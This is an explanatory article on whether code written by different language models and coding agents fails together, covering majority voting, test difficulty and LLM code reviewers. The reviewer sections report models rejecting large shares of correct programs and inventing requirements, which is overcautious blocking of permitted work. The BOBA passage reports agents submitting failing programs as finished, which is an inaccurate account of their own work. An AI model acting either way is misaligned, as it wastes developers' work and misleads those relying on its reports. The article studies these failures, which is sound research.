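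Programs with dissimilar code can still fail on the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues measured code similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines wording, structure and flow of data. Python programs were the least similar, averaging 0.41, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for Java, C and C++. Yet their failures were the most strongly correlated. The researchers suggest that this is because Python programs rely on the same libraries and built-in functions.

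On edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39, mostly because there were more tests. With 20.6 tests, an unchanged correlation of 0.68 would give a score of about 3.0. A score of 3.39 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.77, so failures overlap more on edge cases, but the overlap grew less than the score did. Likewise, the gap between same-model and different-model pairs grew from 0.36 to 0.78 in the score but only from 0.12 to about 0.18 in the correlation.

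All the programs were written at a temperature of 0.6, and a higher setting might make one model's failures more varied. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on three older contest problems. On two of the problems, pairs of programs written at higher temperatures failed together less often. But on one of those two, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 also cut the number of usable programs from 3,723 to 1,964. Pairing programs in different languages, especially C++ with Java, often helped more than raising the temperature, although the largest improvements are uncertain because they depend on few faults.

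The twelve models are also well behind the current ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 100 change requests in large software projects, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with each model ahead on some. This correlation is between whole tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 0.68 for tests within a problem, but it suggests that two leading models with similar averages can have quite different weaknesses. All seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on the hardest task, so they still have some difficulties in common.

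### What a majority vote gains

To see how these correlations affect voting, Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes within groups of three or five programs. A group passes a test if most of its programs pass, and it counts as correct only if it passes every test. Reliability is the share of groups that are correct. This rule is slightly strict, because a group of five fails a test when three programs give three different wrong outputs, even though the output of the two correct programs is the most common.

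A group of good programs can be reliable even if the vote adds nothing. The researchers therefore also calculate redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that the vote actually achieves:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of the members}}{\text{reliability under independence} - \text{average reliability of the members}}$$

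They add up the numerators and denominators over many groups before dividing.

Suppose three programs each fail 3 of 30 tests. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail a particular test is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The vote then passes all 30 tests with a probability of 0.972³⁰, about 43%. If 20% of such groups actually pass every test, their redundancy effectiveness is 0.20/0.43, or 0.47.

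The table shows reliability and effectiveness for different kinds of group. A single program had an average reliability of 0.88.

| Programs in the group | Reliability, three programs | Effectiveness, three programs | Reliability, five programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
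| All in one language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| All from one prompt | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Voting among five programs reduced the failure rate from 12% to 9%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced it to roughly 5%, so the actual reduction was 44% of the possible gain. Adding more programs from the same model helped least. In groups of three, voting was more effective for all twelve models when their programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of their own.

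The starting value of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 68% of the filtered programs were fully correct. Averaging by problem could explain some of the difference. The 0.88 could also be the average share of tests passed, if the partly correct programs passed about 63% of theirs, but the paper defines reliability differently. The absolute figures are therefore uncertain, though the comparisons of effectiveness may still be sound.

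Groups from one model had the highest reliability, 0.94, despite having the lowest effectiveness. They were more reliable because the filter kept more programs from strong models. Each model wrote 75 programs per problem. If the filter keeps all 75 from a strong model and 20 from a weak one, there are about 17.3 million ways to choose five programs from the strong model and only 15,504 from the weak one, so more than 99.9% of the possible single-model groups come from the strong model. For groups of three, the share is 98.3%. This difference may partly explain why the reliability of single-model groups rose from 0.92 to 0.94 as the groups got larger.

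The 0.94 is therefore no reason to vote within one model instead of adding another. It is more useful to compare pairs with the best single model. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 without voting, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. These figures cover only programs that passed the filter, and 20% of all GPT-OSS programs were wrong. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, had the highest effectiveness, 0.69 with five programs. For one pair of weak models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a vote among five programs was less reliable than the average member, since two wrong programs can outvote a correct one.

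Voting can also miss most of the benefit of combining models. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) combined ten models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Together, the models solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model, counting a problem as solved if any of them solved it. But when they selected the programs most similar to the others, they often selected mistakes that several models shared. Selecting a varied set of programs captured up to 95% of the combined models' potential, though a user would still need tests to identify the correct program in the set.

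### Whether some tests are simply harder

The independence baseline assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any test. If some tests are harder than others, even unrelated programs will tend to fail together, a problem well known from earlier research on N-version programming. Suppose each program has an 80% chance of failing each of two hard tests and a 5% chance of failing each of eight easy ones. If the programs' failures are otherwise unrelated, pairs in which both programs fail at least one test will have an average score of about 1.8. That is close to the observed 2.04, so the average score alone isn't enough to show that the models share any particular weakness.

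Nogueira and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but they accept that difficulty can still vary within each group. The reason for the overlap hardly matters to a user relying on a vote, because if most of the programs fail a test, the vote fails too, whether the test is hard or the models share a misconception. The reason matters more when choosing another model, because a different model may avoid a shared misconception but won't necessarily do better on a hard test.

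How hard a test is depends partly on which model wrote the program. If the same tests were equally hard for every model, the scores for different pairs of models should be fairly similar, but they ranged from 0.80 to 2.40. Almeida and colleagues also compared the models' programs with thousands written by people before language models were common. On one problem, about 43% of the human programs failed each of 3,725 tests, compared with about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. On another, the commercial models had high failure rates on 98 of 99 tests that people mostly found easier, probably because the models got the output format wrong.

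Correcting for difficulty can hide errors that models really share. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated the difficulty of every question in a multiple-choice test from the answers of 72 models, which removed much of the models' apparent excess agreement. But when they used only OpenAI's models, which probably share errors, the calculation treated those errors as difficulty and hid the correlation. The correlation reappeared as they added other models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, still found excess shared errors among 38 models after estimating from the other models how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Three of Nogueira and colleagues' twelve models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so estimating difficulty from those twelve could hide some real dependence.

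On larger programming tasks, the co-failure score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), four models each failed 18 of 61 tasks. A typical pair shared 12 failures, compared with 5.3 expected under independence, and the co-failure score was 4.1. But every model in the study failed the same nine tasks. Without those nine, each of the four models failed 9 of 52 tasks, a typical pair shared three failures compared with 1.6 expected, and the score fell to 1.4. This is probably too low, because excluding those nine tasks removes only shared failures. Comparing the two scores gives a rough idea of how much of the overlap could come from task difficulty.

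### The faults behind the failures

To find out why programs failed, Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs for 15 problems. They chose mainly problems with very high or very low overlap, so the sample isn't representative.

Where overlap was high, many programs had the same obvious fault. In one problem, they repeated an operation *K* times when a formula would have given the answer immediately, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest models. In another problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory for local variables. These cases support both explanations of the overlap: large inputs are harder for any slow program, and some models use slow methods much more often than others.

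Even when the programs had few failed tests in common, they often failed for the same reason. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs had 16 patterns of passed and failed tests, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 11 of the 34 programs and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote 6.

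The researchers call this an illusion of diversity, which is a fair warning against reading a low co-failure score as evidence that the models reason differently. The distinction matters less for voting, because if two programs share a misconception but fail on different inputs, a third program can still help outvote each of them. But the inputs in actual use may differ from the tests and trigger the misconception in several programs at once.

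The problems had been public since 2021, so the models may have learned some of these faults from the same data. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains the overlap, because the strongest models had the least correlated failures and a memorised correct solution would not count as a failure. But the contest archive behind PROBE also contains many incorrect submissions, and the experiment can't rule out that models trained on them learned the same mistakes.

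## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated with coding agents

The 224 contest problems had about 30 tests each, too few to detect a program that fails once in several thousand inputs. Failures that rare still matter in software that runs continuously. They were the subject of a 1986 experiment with human programmers, which researchers repeated with coding agents in June 2026.

### Twenty-seven students and a missile interceptor

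N-version programming dates from the late 1970s and copies the practice of installing spare hardware. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million. Some proponents hoped voting would also make extensive testing of each program unnecessary.

These benefits depend on failures being unrelated, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program in Pascal. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. It receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area. It then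 combines the results according to rules supplied with the input. It produces 241 yes-or-no outputs, including intermediate results, and a single wrong output counts as a failure.

Each student got 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because using the same ones might have removed the errors that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

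Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The shared errors occurred at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers only to six significant digits, so borderline cases came out differently. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Programs with different errors could also fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) attributes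 this to special inputs that cause trouble in several parts of the solution.

Proponents of the method objected that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the errors. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that a NASA experiment with 20 programs also found dependent failures, even though its process was close to the one the proponents recommended.

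### Sixty-nine agents, one specification

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models, each in one of five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, giving 69 combinations of harness, model and language. The agents also received 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers.

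Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong outputs. The agents got no chance to repair a rejected program. All six Cursor attempts passed, compared with 8 of 15 from Gemini. Across all agents, 18 of 23 Python attempts passed, compared with 13 of 23 in Pascal.

The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. To calculate how often two or more should fail together by chance, Ron and colleagues used the 1986 formula. If program *i* fails on a share $p_i$ of the *T* inputs, then

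$$P_0=\prod_i(1-p_i), \qquad P_1=\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j), \qquad \mu=T\,(1-P_0-P_1)$$

*P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that no program fails on a given input, and *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that exactly one does. The probability that at least two fail is therefore 1 − *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>, and μ is the expected number of inputs on which this happens. For two programs that each fail on 419 of a million inputs, μ is 0.18.

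For all 48 programs, the formula predicts 115 inputs with joint failures, but 429 occurred. The excess is 29 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. The table compares the two experiments. Some of its figures are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
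| Median failures per program | 97 | 0 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs with joint failures, expected | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with joint failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |

The agents' programs were more reliable, although Shape of Code suggests that the 1986 error rate was high because the programmers were students. The number of inputs on which at least two programs failed is a misleading measure of independence, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or 18. The agents' count of 429 is 3.7 times the expected number, while the 1986 count of 1,255 is about ten times, which makes the agents' failures appear more independent.

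The published results for pairs and groups of programs show how the 429 arose. Eighteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of the 18 failed on nothing else. Two other programs both failed on another ten inputs. If every pair of programs that fails on the same input is counted separately, the students' total is about 4,550, or 36 times the expected number, while the agents' total is about 64,000, or roughly 550 times the expected number.

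### The circle through three points

The error behind the 419 inputs concerns conditions 9 and 14 of the 15. Condition 9 is true if some set of three points, separated by given gaps in the list, doesn't fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

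The smallest enclosing circle of a triangle is the same as its circumcircle if every angle is less than 90 degrees. If one angle is greater than 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. The points fit in a circle of radius 2.2, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

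This function calculates the right radius from the side lengths, with `c` as the longest:

```python
def smallest_radius(a, b, c, area):
    if a*a + b*b <= c*c:
        return c / 2
    return a*b*c / (4*area)
```

The last line is the textbook formula for the circumcircle. Leaving out the two lines before it produces the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Pascal program checks, as a precaution, that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the given circle. The three points above pass that check, but the program still uses the circumcircle.

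The missing case is a mistake in geometry, so changing the language doesn't prevent it. The formula is the same in Pascal, Python and Rust, and it gives the right answer for many triangles. Five of the 18 affected programs were in Pascal, five in Python and eight in Rust. The harness made little difference either. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 65% of those from the same harness and 55% of those from different harnesses failed on exactly the same inputs.

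The acceptance tests rarely caught the error, because a program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. The mistake concerns all flat triangles, but it rarely causes a failure because Condition 9 is true if any set of three points is too spread out, so a wrong answer about another set usually changes nothing. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this error masking. He notes that it makes even unrelated errors appear together, since they become visible only on inputs where nothing else determines the result. The interceptor program has an unusual number of such conditions, and Bishop considers it something of a worst case.

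Masking may also explain why condition 2 rarely appears among the failures, although it applies the same test as condition 9 to consecutive points. With 100 points, a program checks 98 sets of points for condition 2 but may check only one for condition 9, depending on the gaps.

### Errors that come from the specification

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this is hard to accept for the circle error. The specified condition is whether three points can be contained within or on a circle of a given radius. It has only one reasonable reading, and 30 of the 48 programs got it right. Some of the other failures they analyze are also plain mistakes, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the specification requires the distance to the whole line.

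Conditions 3 and 10 do contain an ambiguity. Each is true if three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a given tolerance. The specification's glossary allows the angle to be measured either clockwise or anticlockwise. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, because an angle smaller than π − ε in one direction is larger than π + ε in the other.

The comparison to six significant digits breaks this symmetry. Suppose ε is 3.1 and the angle is 0.041592 radians. The angle is smaller than the lower limit of about 0.0415927, so the condition is true. If the angle is measured the other way, it is about 6.2415933 and the upper limit is about 6.2415927. Both are 6.24159 to six digits, so the program treats them as equal and the condition is false. The reference program uses the first method. The failing programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second, so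 they count as wrong even though they followed the glossary.

These are probably the two programs that shared ten failures. If so, the ambiguity accounts for about 10 of the 429 inputs and the circle error for the other 419. Better wording would have fixed the ambiguity, as would a formal specification like those used with Dafny. Better wording would not have led a model to handle the missing case in the geometry, though an explicit warning about flat triangles might have helped.

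Ambiguity was a bigger problem in other experiments. In one that Bishop describes, on a reactor shutdown system, 12 of the 104 errors came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 errors remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the other errors but was much less effective against misunderstandings of the task.

An ambiguous sentence doesn't always produce a shared error, because programmers may interpret it differently. In another reactor project, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every error found by comparing the finished programs came from omissions or ambiguities. Five of these errors appeared in only one program, and the other two each appeared in two programs. The students in the 1986 experiment could ask about unclear passages by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to everyone. The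 agents had only the documents, so each had to interpret unclear passages alone.

### Why difficulty alone produces joint failures

It is tempting to conclude that the agents fail together because their models learned from much the same text. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculate how many joint failures can arise merely because some inputs are harder than others, as some of the contest tests were. They imagine a large population of programs that people might write for one specification, and call θ the share of the population that fails on a particular input. If two programs are drawn at random from this population, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is

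$$\text{average of }\theta^2 = (\text{average of }\theta)^2 + \text{variance of }\theta$$

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely the case.

Suppose 20% of programs fail on each input in one half of the inputs, and none fail on the other half. A program then fails on 10% of inputs on average, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1%. But they fail together on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the difficult half and never on the easy half, or 2% overall. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore double the rate of joint failures, so an excess of them doesn't prove that shared training is the cause.

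The same variation weakens voting. A majority of three programs fails on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, that is 10.4% on the difficult half and so 5.2% overall, compared with 2.8% if failures were independent. Voting therefore about halves the failure rate, whereas with independent failures it would cut the rate by almost three quarters. In a case that Eckhardt and Lee thought realistic, with programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000, it took 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if failures were independent.

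If more than half of the population fails on an input, voting makes failure on that input more likely. When θ is 60%, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and larger groups fail even more often.

On the 419 inputs, θ is 18/48, or 37.5%, and on almost all others it is close to zero. That variation is enough to produce the excess of joint failures. The cause could be shared training data, or flat triangles could be easy for anyone to forget. The students also failed together about ten times as often as expected, although they hadn't been trained on the same internet text. But they had probably learned geometry from similar books, so shared training and difficult inputs aren't clearly separate explanations even for people. The specification has been public since the 1980s, and some models may have seen other people's solutions to it.

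Shared training would be a better explanation if some models made the error consistently and others never did. One hint of this is that none of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed on any input. If the circle error occurred at random across programs, the chance that all 11 would avoid it is about 0.2%. But the 11 programs came from at most five closely related GPT models. If each model either always handles the missing case or never does, the result amounts to at most five successes, which could easily be luck. Codex also ran only GPT models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

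Differences between models would help voting. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty across inputs. If one kind of programmer fails on 20% of the first half of the inputs and another kind on 20% of the second half, a program of the first kind and one of the second never fail on the same input. Joint failures can then be rarer than if the programs failed independently. But models from different vendors don't necessarily have different patterns of difficulty, as the circle error shows.

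### What the vote corrected

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible triples from the 48 programs and took each triple's majority output on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples. They call this clear evidence for N-version programming with agents.

Most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, 56% of all the failures in the experiment. Without it, single programs average 173 failures and triples average 123, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

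The average failures per million inputs can be split by their cause:

| Cause of the failure | Single program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Circle error shared by 18 programs | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost all failures unique to one program but did little against the shared error, because a triple fails on all 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members contain that error. 5,406 triples (31%) failed this way, while 37.5% of single programs contained the error. Voting in groups of five would lower the share of failing groups only to about 27%.

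The 1986 programs gained much more from voting. Knight and Leveson report that voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. Here too one program caused half of the failures, but 40 is still only about a ninth of the average for the other 26 programs. The students made a greater variety of mistakes, and voting works best when programs make different mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting on their 224 contest problems achieved less than half of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

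Ron and colleagues also point out that 11,844 triples, or 68%, had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. In 10,296 of these triples, at least two of the three programs were faultless, so the majority could not be wrong. Voting was most useful in the other 1,548 (9% of all triples), where two or three programs were faulty but their errors didn't coincide.

A faultless majority still protects a user who doesn't know which program is faulty. Bishop calculates that if a share *p* of programs is faultless, at least two programs in a random triple are faultless with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). At 50%, the result is also 50%, so this kind of protection adds nothing. At 56%, the agents' share, it is 59%, and at 90% it is 97%. Voting of this kind therefore helps most when the individual programs are already good. A user who knew in advance that Codex's programs were faultless would have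 gained nothing from voting.

Voting also limits the damage from an unlucky choice. One of the 48 programs failed 10,469 times, while the worst triple failed 419 times.

Disagreement between programs may be more useful than the vote. Of the 5,406 triples that failed on the 419 inputs, 4,590 contained one program that gave the right output and lost the vote. In the other 816, about 5% of all triples, all three programs agreed on the wrong answer. A developer who compares the three programs' outputs before release and investigates every difference will find the circle error in the 4,590 triples where the vote would have hidden it. This takes many inputs, but they are easy to generate. The error appears about once in 2,400 random inputs, so 10,000 of them would have a more than 98% chance of revealing it.

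Bishop reports that a comparison of this kind found 31 of 33 errors in one of the reactor projects, where the researchers examined all three programs after any discrepancy. Some systems also check for disagreement during operation. Knight and Leveson mention the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, where a lasting difference between two programs running side by side disconnects the system, and Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree. Both systems need a safe state to fall back on, which may not exist for a program that determines whether to launch an interceptor.

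All the figures for agents come from a single specification, and Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of harness, model and language. A second run of the same model might include a case that the first run left out of the circle calculation, or omit one that the first run included, so the experiment can't show whether a model makes an error consistently or only occasionally. The benefit of voting could also be very different for another specification. Here the most common error affected 18 of 48 programs. If it had affected 30, voting would have made failures more frequent on the inputs that trigger it.

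## Language models as reviewers of code

Writing several versions of every program is expensive, so developers more often have a model write one version and a different model, or the same model in a new session, review it. An LLM reviewer reads the task description and the code and judges whether the code is correct. Some can also run the program, but unlike a proof checker, none can guarantee that the program is correct.

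A reviewer can accept wrong code (a false acceptance), which lets a bug reach the user. It can also reject correct code (a false rejection), which wastes time and may lead someone to replace a working program with a broken one.

### What the two errors cost

Suppose a model writes a wrong program on 20% of tasks, and a reviewer misses 25% of bugs in general. If someone fixes or withholds every program the reviewer rejects, a buggy program ships on 5% of tasks (0.20 × 0.25). But if the reviewer shares the model's blind spots and misses 60% of that model's bugs, a buggy program ships on 12% of tasks, more than twice the rate expected from the reviewer's general record.

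Suppose the reviewer also rejects 10% of correct programs, which means it rejects a correct program on 8% of all tasks. If it misses 25% of the bugs, it rejects wrong programs on 15% of tasks, so about two thirds of its rejections are justified. If it misses 60% of the bugs, only half of its rejections are justified.

Neither error rate means much without the other, because a reviewer that rejects everything never lets a bug through. Youden's *J* combines them:

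$$J = \text{share of wrong programs rejected} - \text{share of correct programs rejected}$$

*J* is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In the example, it is 0.65 for the reviewer that misses 25% of the bugs and 0.30 for the one that misses 60%.

### Judging programs against a written description

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. The models saw only correct programs, so every rejection was a mistake. One prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the program met its specification. A longer one also asked the model to explain its verdict and fix any program it rejected. The table shows the percentage of correct programs each model rejected,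 first with the short prompt and then with the long one.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 → 89.0 | 36.3 → 69.1 | 37.5 → 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 → 47.0 | 33.5 → 38.5 | 27.5 → 27.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 → 33.0 | 43.1 → 44.7 | 20.0 → 25.0 |

The paper reports that the long prompt lowered accuracy by about 20 to 40 points, but only GPT-4o's fell that much. The other two models lost between 0 and 11 points.

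Jin and Chen attribute this to over-correction, in which a model asked to justify its answer and repair the code starts to treat the code as defective. The long prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led GPT-4o to the wrong verdict. Asking for an explanation seems to have been enough to make it stricter.

The paper also tests prompts that don't ask for a fix. One asks the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o rejected only 14.6% of the correct HumanEval programs. But the experiment included no incorrect programs, so a prompt that merely made the model more lenient would have looked just as good.

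The follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), fills this gap by pairing every correct program with a faulty one. On HumanEval with the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models tested, accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. With the long prompt, it accepted 0.6% and rejected 36.0%. GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs with the long prompt, but the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. The longer prompt led both models to accept fewer faulty programs but reject more correct ones.

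The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs with the short prompt in 2025, but 26.2% in the follow-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% with the long prompt in one experiment and 46.0% in another in the same paper. Some rejections may also be reasonable, because a description can allow a reading other than the one the reference solution implements.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half described a supposed logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. To filter out such rejections, they ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests, and discarded the rejection if the original passed and the fix failed or behaved the same. This cut Claude's false rejections on HumanEval from 46.0% to 8.7%,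 but raised its false acceptances from 1.9% to 3.1%. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, though, and a developer who has good tests can run the program on them directly. Without tests, it may help to ask the reviewer for an input that makes the program fail, and then try it.

### Current models and the bugs that agents miss

The faulty programs in that study contained small, known defects, which the better models usually noticed. Bugs that remain after an agent has tested its own work are much harder to find. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) collected such bugs from ten current models, which worked through series of 20 requests in real Python projects. For each model, they took 109 programs that it had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests, and paired each with a correct program by the same model for the same request.

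All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs without being told who had written them. They could run the code and write their own tests, but couldn't see the hidden ones. The table shows the results for six of the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Correct programs rejected (%) | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
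| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 0.01 |

Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra caught the most bugs, but only because it rejected more than half of the programs it reviewed. If 20% of a writer's programs are wrong, about 20% of the programs that GPT-6 Astra rejects will be wrong too, so a developer learns almost nothing from its verdict. A rejection by Opus 5.5 is more informative, since about 42% of the programs it rejects would be wrong. But Opus 5.5 would still miss bugs on 15% of tasks.

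Running code helped the reviewers little. Their own tests failed the wrong program and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. A reviewer that misunderstands a requirement will probably make the same mistake in its tests.

Some of these bugs may have been impossible to identify from the description. Language models wrote the descriptions from the hidden tests, and no person has systematically reviewed them. Before a later round of rewriting, two strong models failed to solve a fifth of the requests in 16 attempts. Three models later approved every description, but they could see the hidden tests, which made it easier for them to overlook details missing from the descriptions.

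In these projects, a false acceptance also affected later work. An agent failed about twice as often on a request when the code it built on contained an unnoticed mistake. A reliable outside signal helped more than the reviewers could. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that a hidden test had failed and allowed one repair, the average share of series completed rose from 51% to 59%.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

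Whether a different model avoids the blind spots of the model that wrote the code depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for multiple-choice questions and job applications, not for code. The paper used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. It also used 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

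When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even if they came from different developers. According to the fitted equation, when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The increase is about 13 percentage points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. Picking the two best models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes.

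Programs may behave differently. In the experiment with twelve models and 224 contest problems, the stronger models' failures overlapped less than the weaker models' failures did. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked whether they chose the same option, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 right and misses every question the judge misses. If they choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20 questions, the judge gives the weaker model 72 points instead of 60. A model that is better than the judge loses points when it correctly answers questions the judge got wrong. In the study's data, judges overrated less accurate models,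 especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. The effect on code review could be smaller, since a reviewer may notice a bug in a program it could not have written correctly itself.

Tieman and Markou tried to predict which of their 38 models would fail together from how the models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' answers together. If *s* and *l* are the smaller and larger of the two texts' compressed sizes, and *t* is the compressed size of both texts joined together, the distance is

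$$\text{distance}=\frac{t-s}{l}$$

For two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 180 bytes together, the distance is (180 − 100)/120, or 0.67. The distance is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for texts with nothing in common. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that remained when they shuffled the bytes, since it reflects only which characters a model uses.

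Models that were further apart tended to share fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, none of which involved code. The correlation between distance and shared errors averaged −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. Distance therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in rank between pairs, too little to guide the choice of a reviewer.

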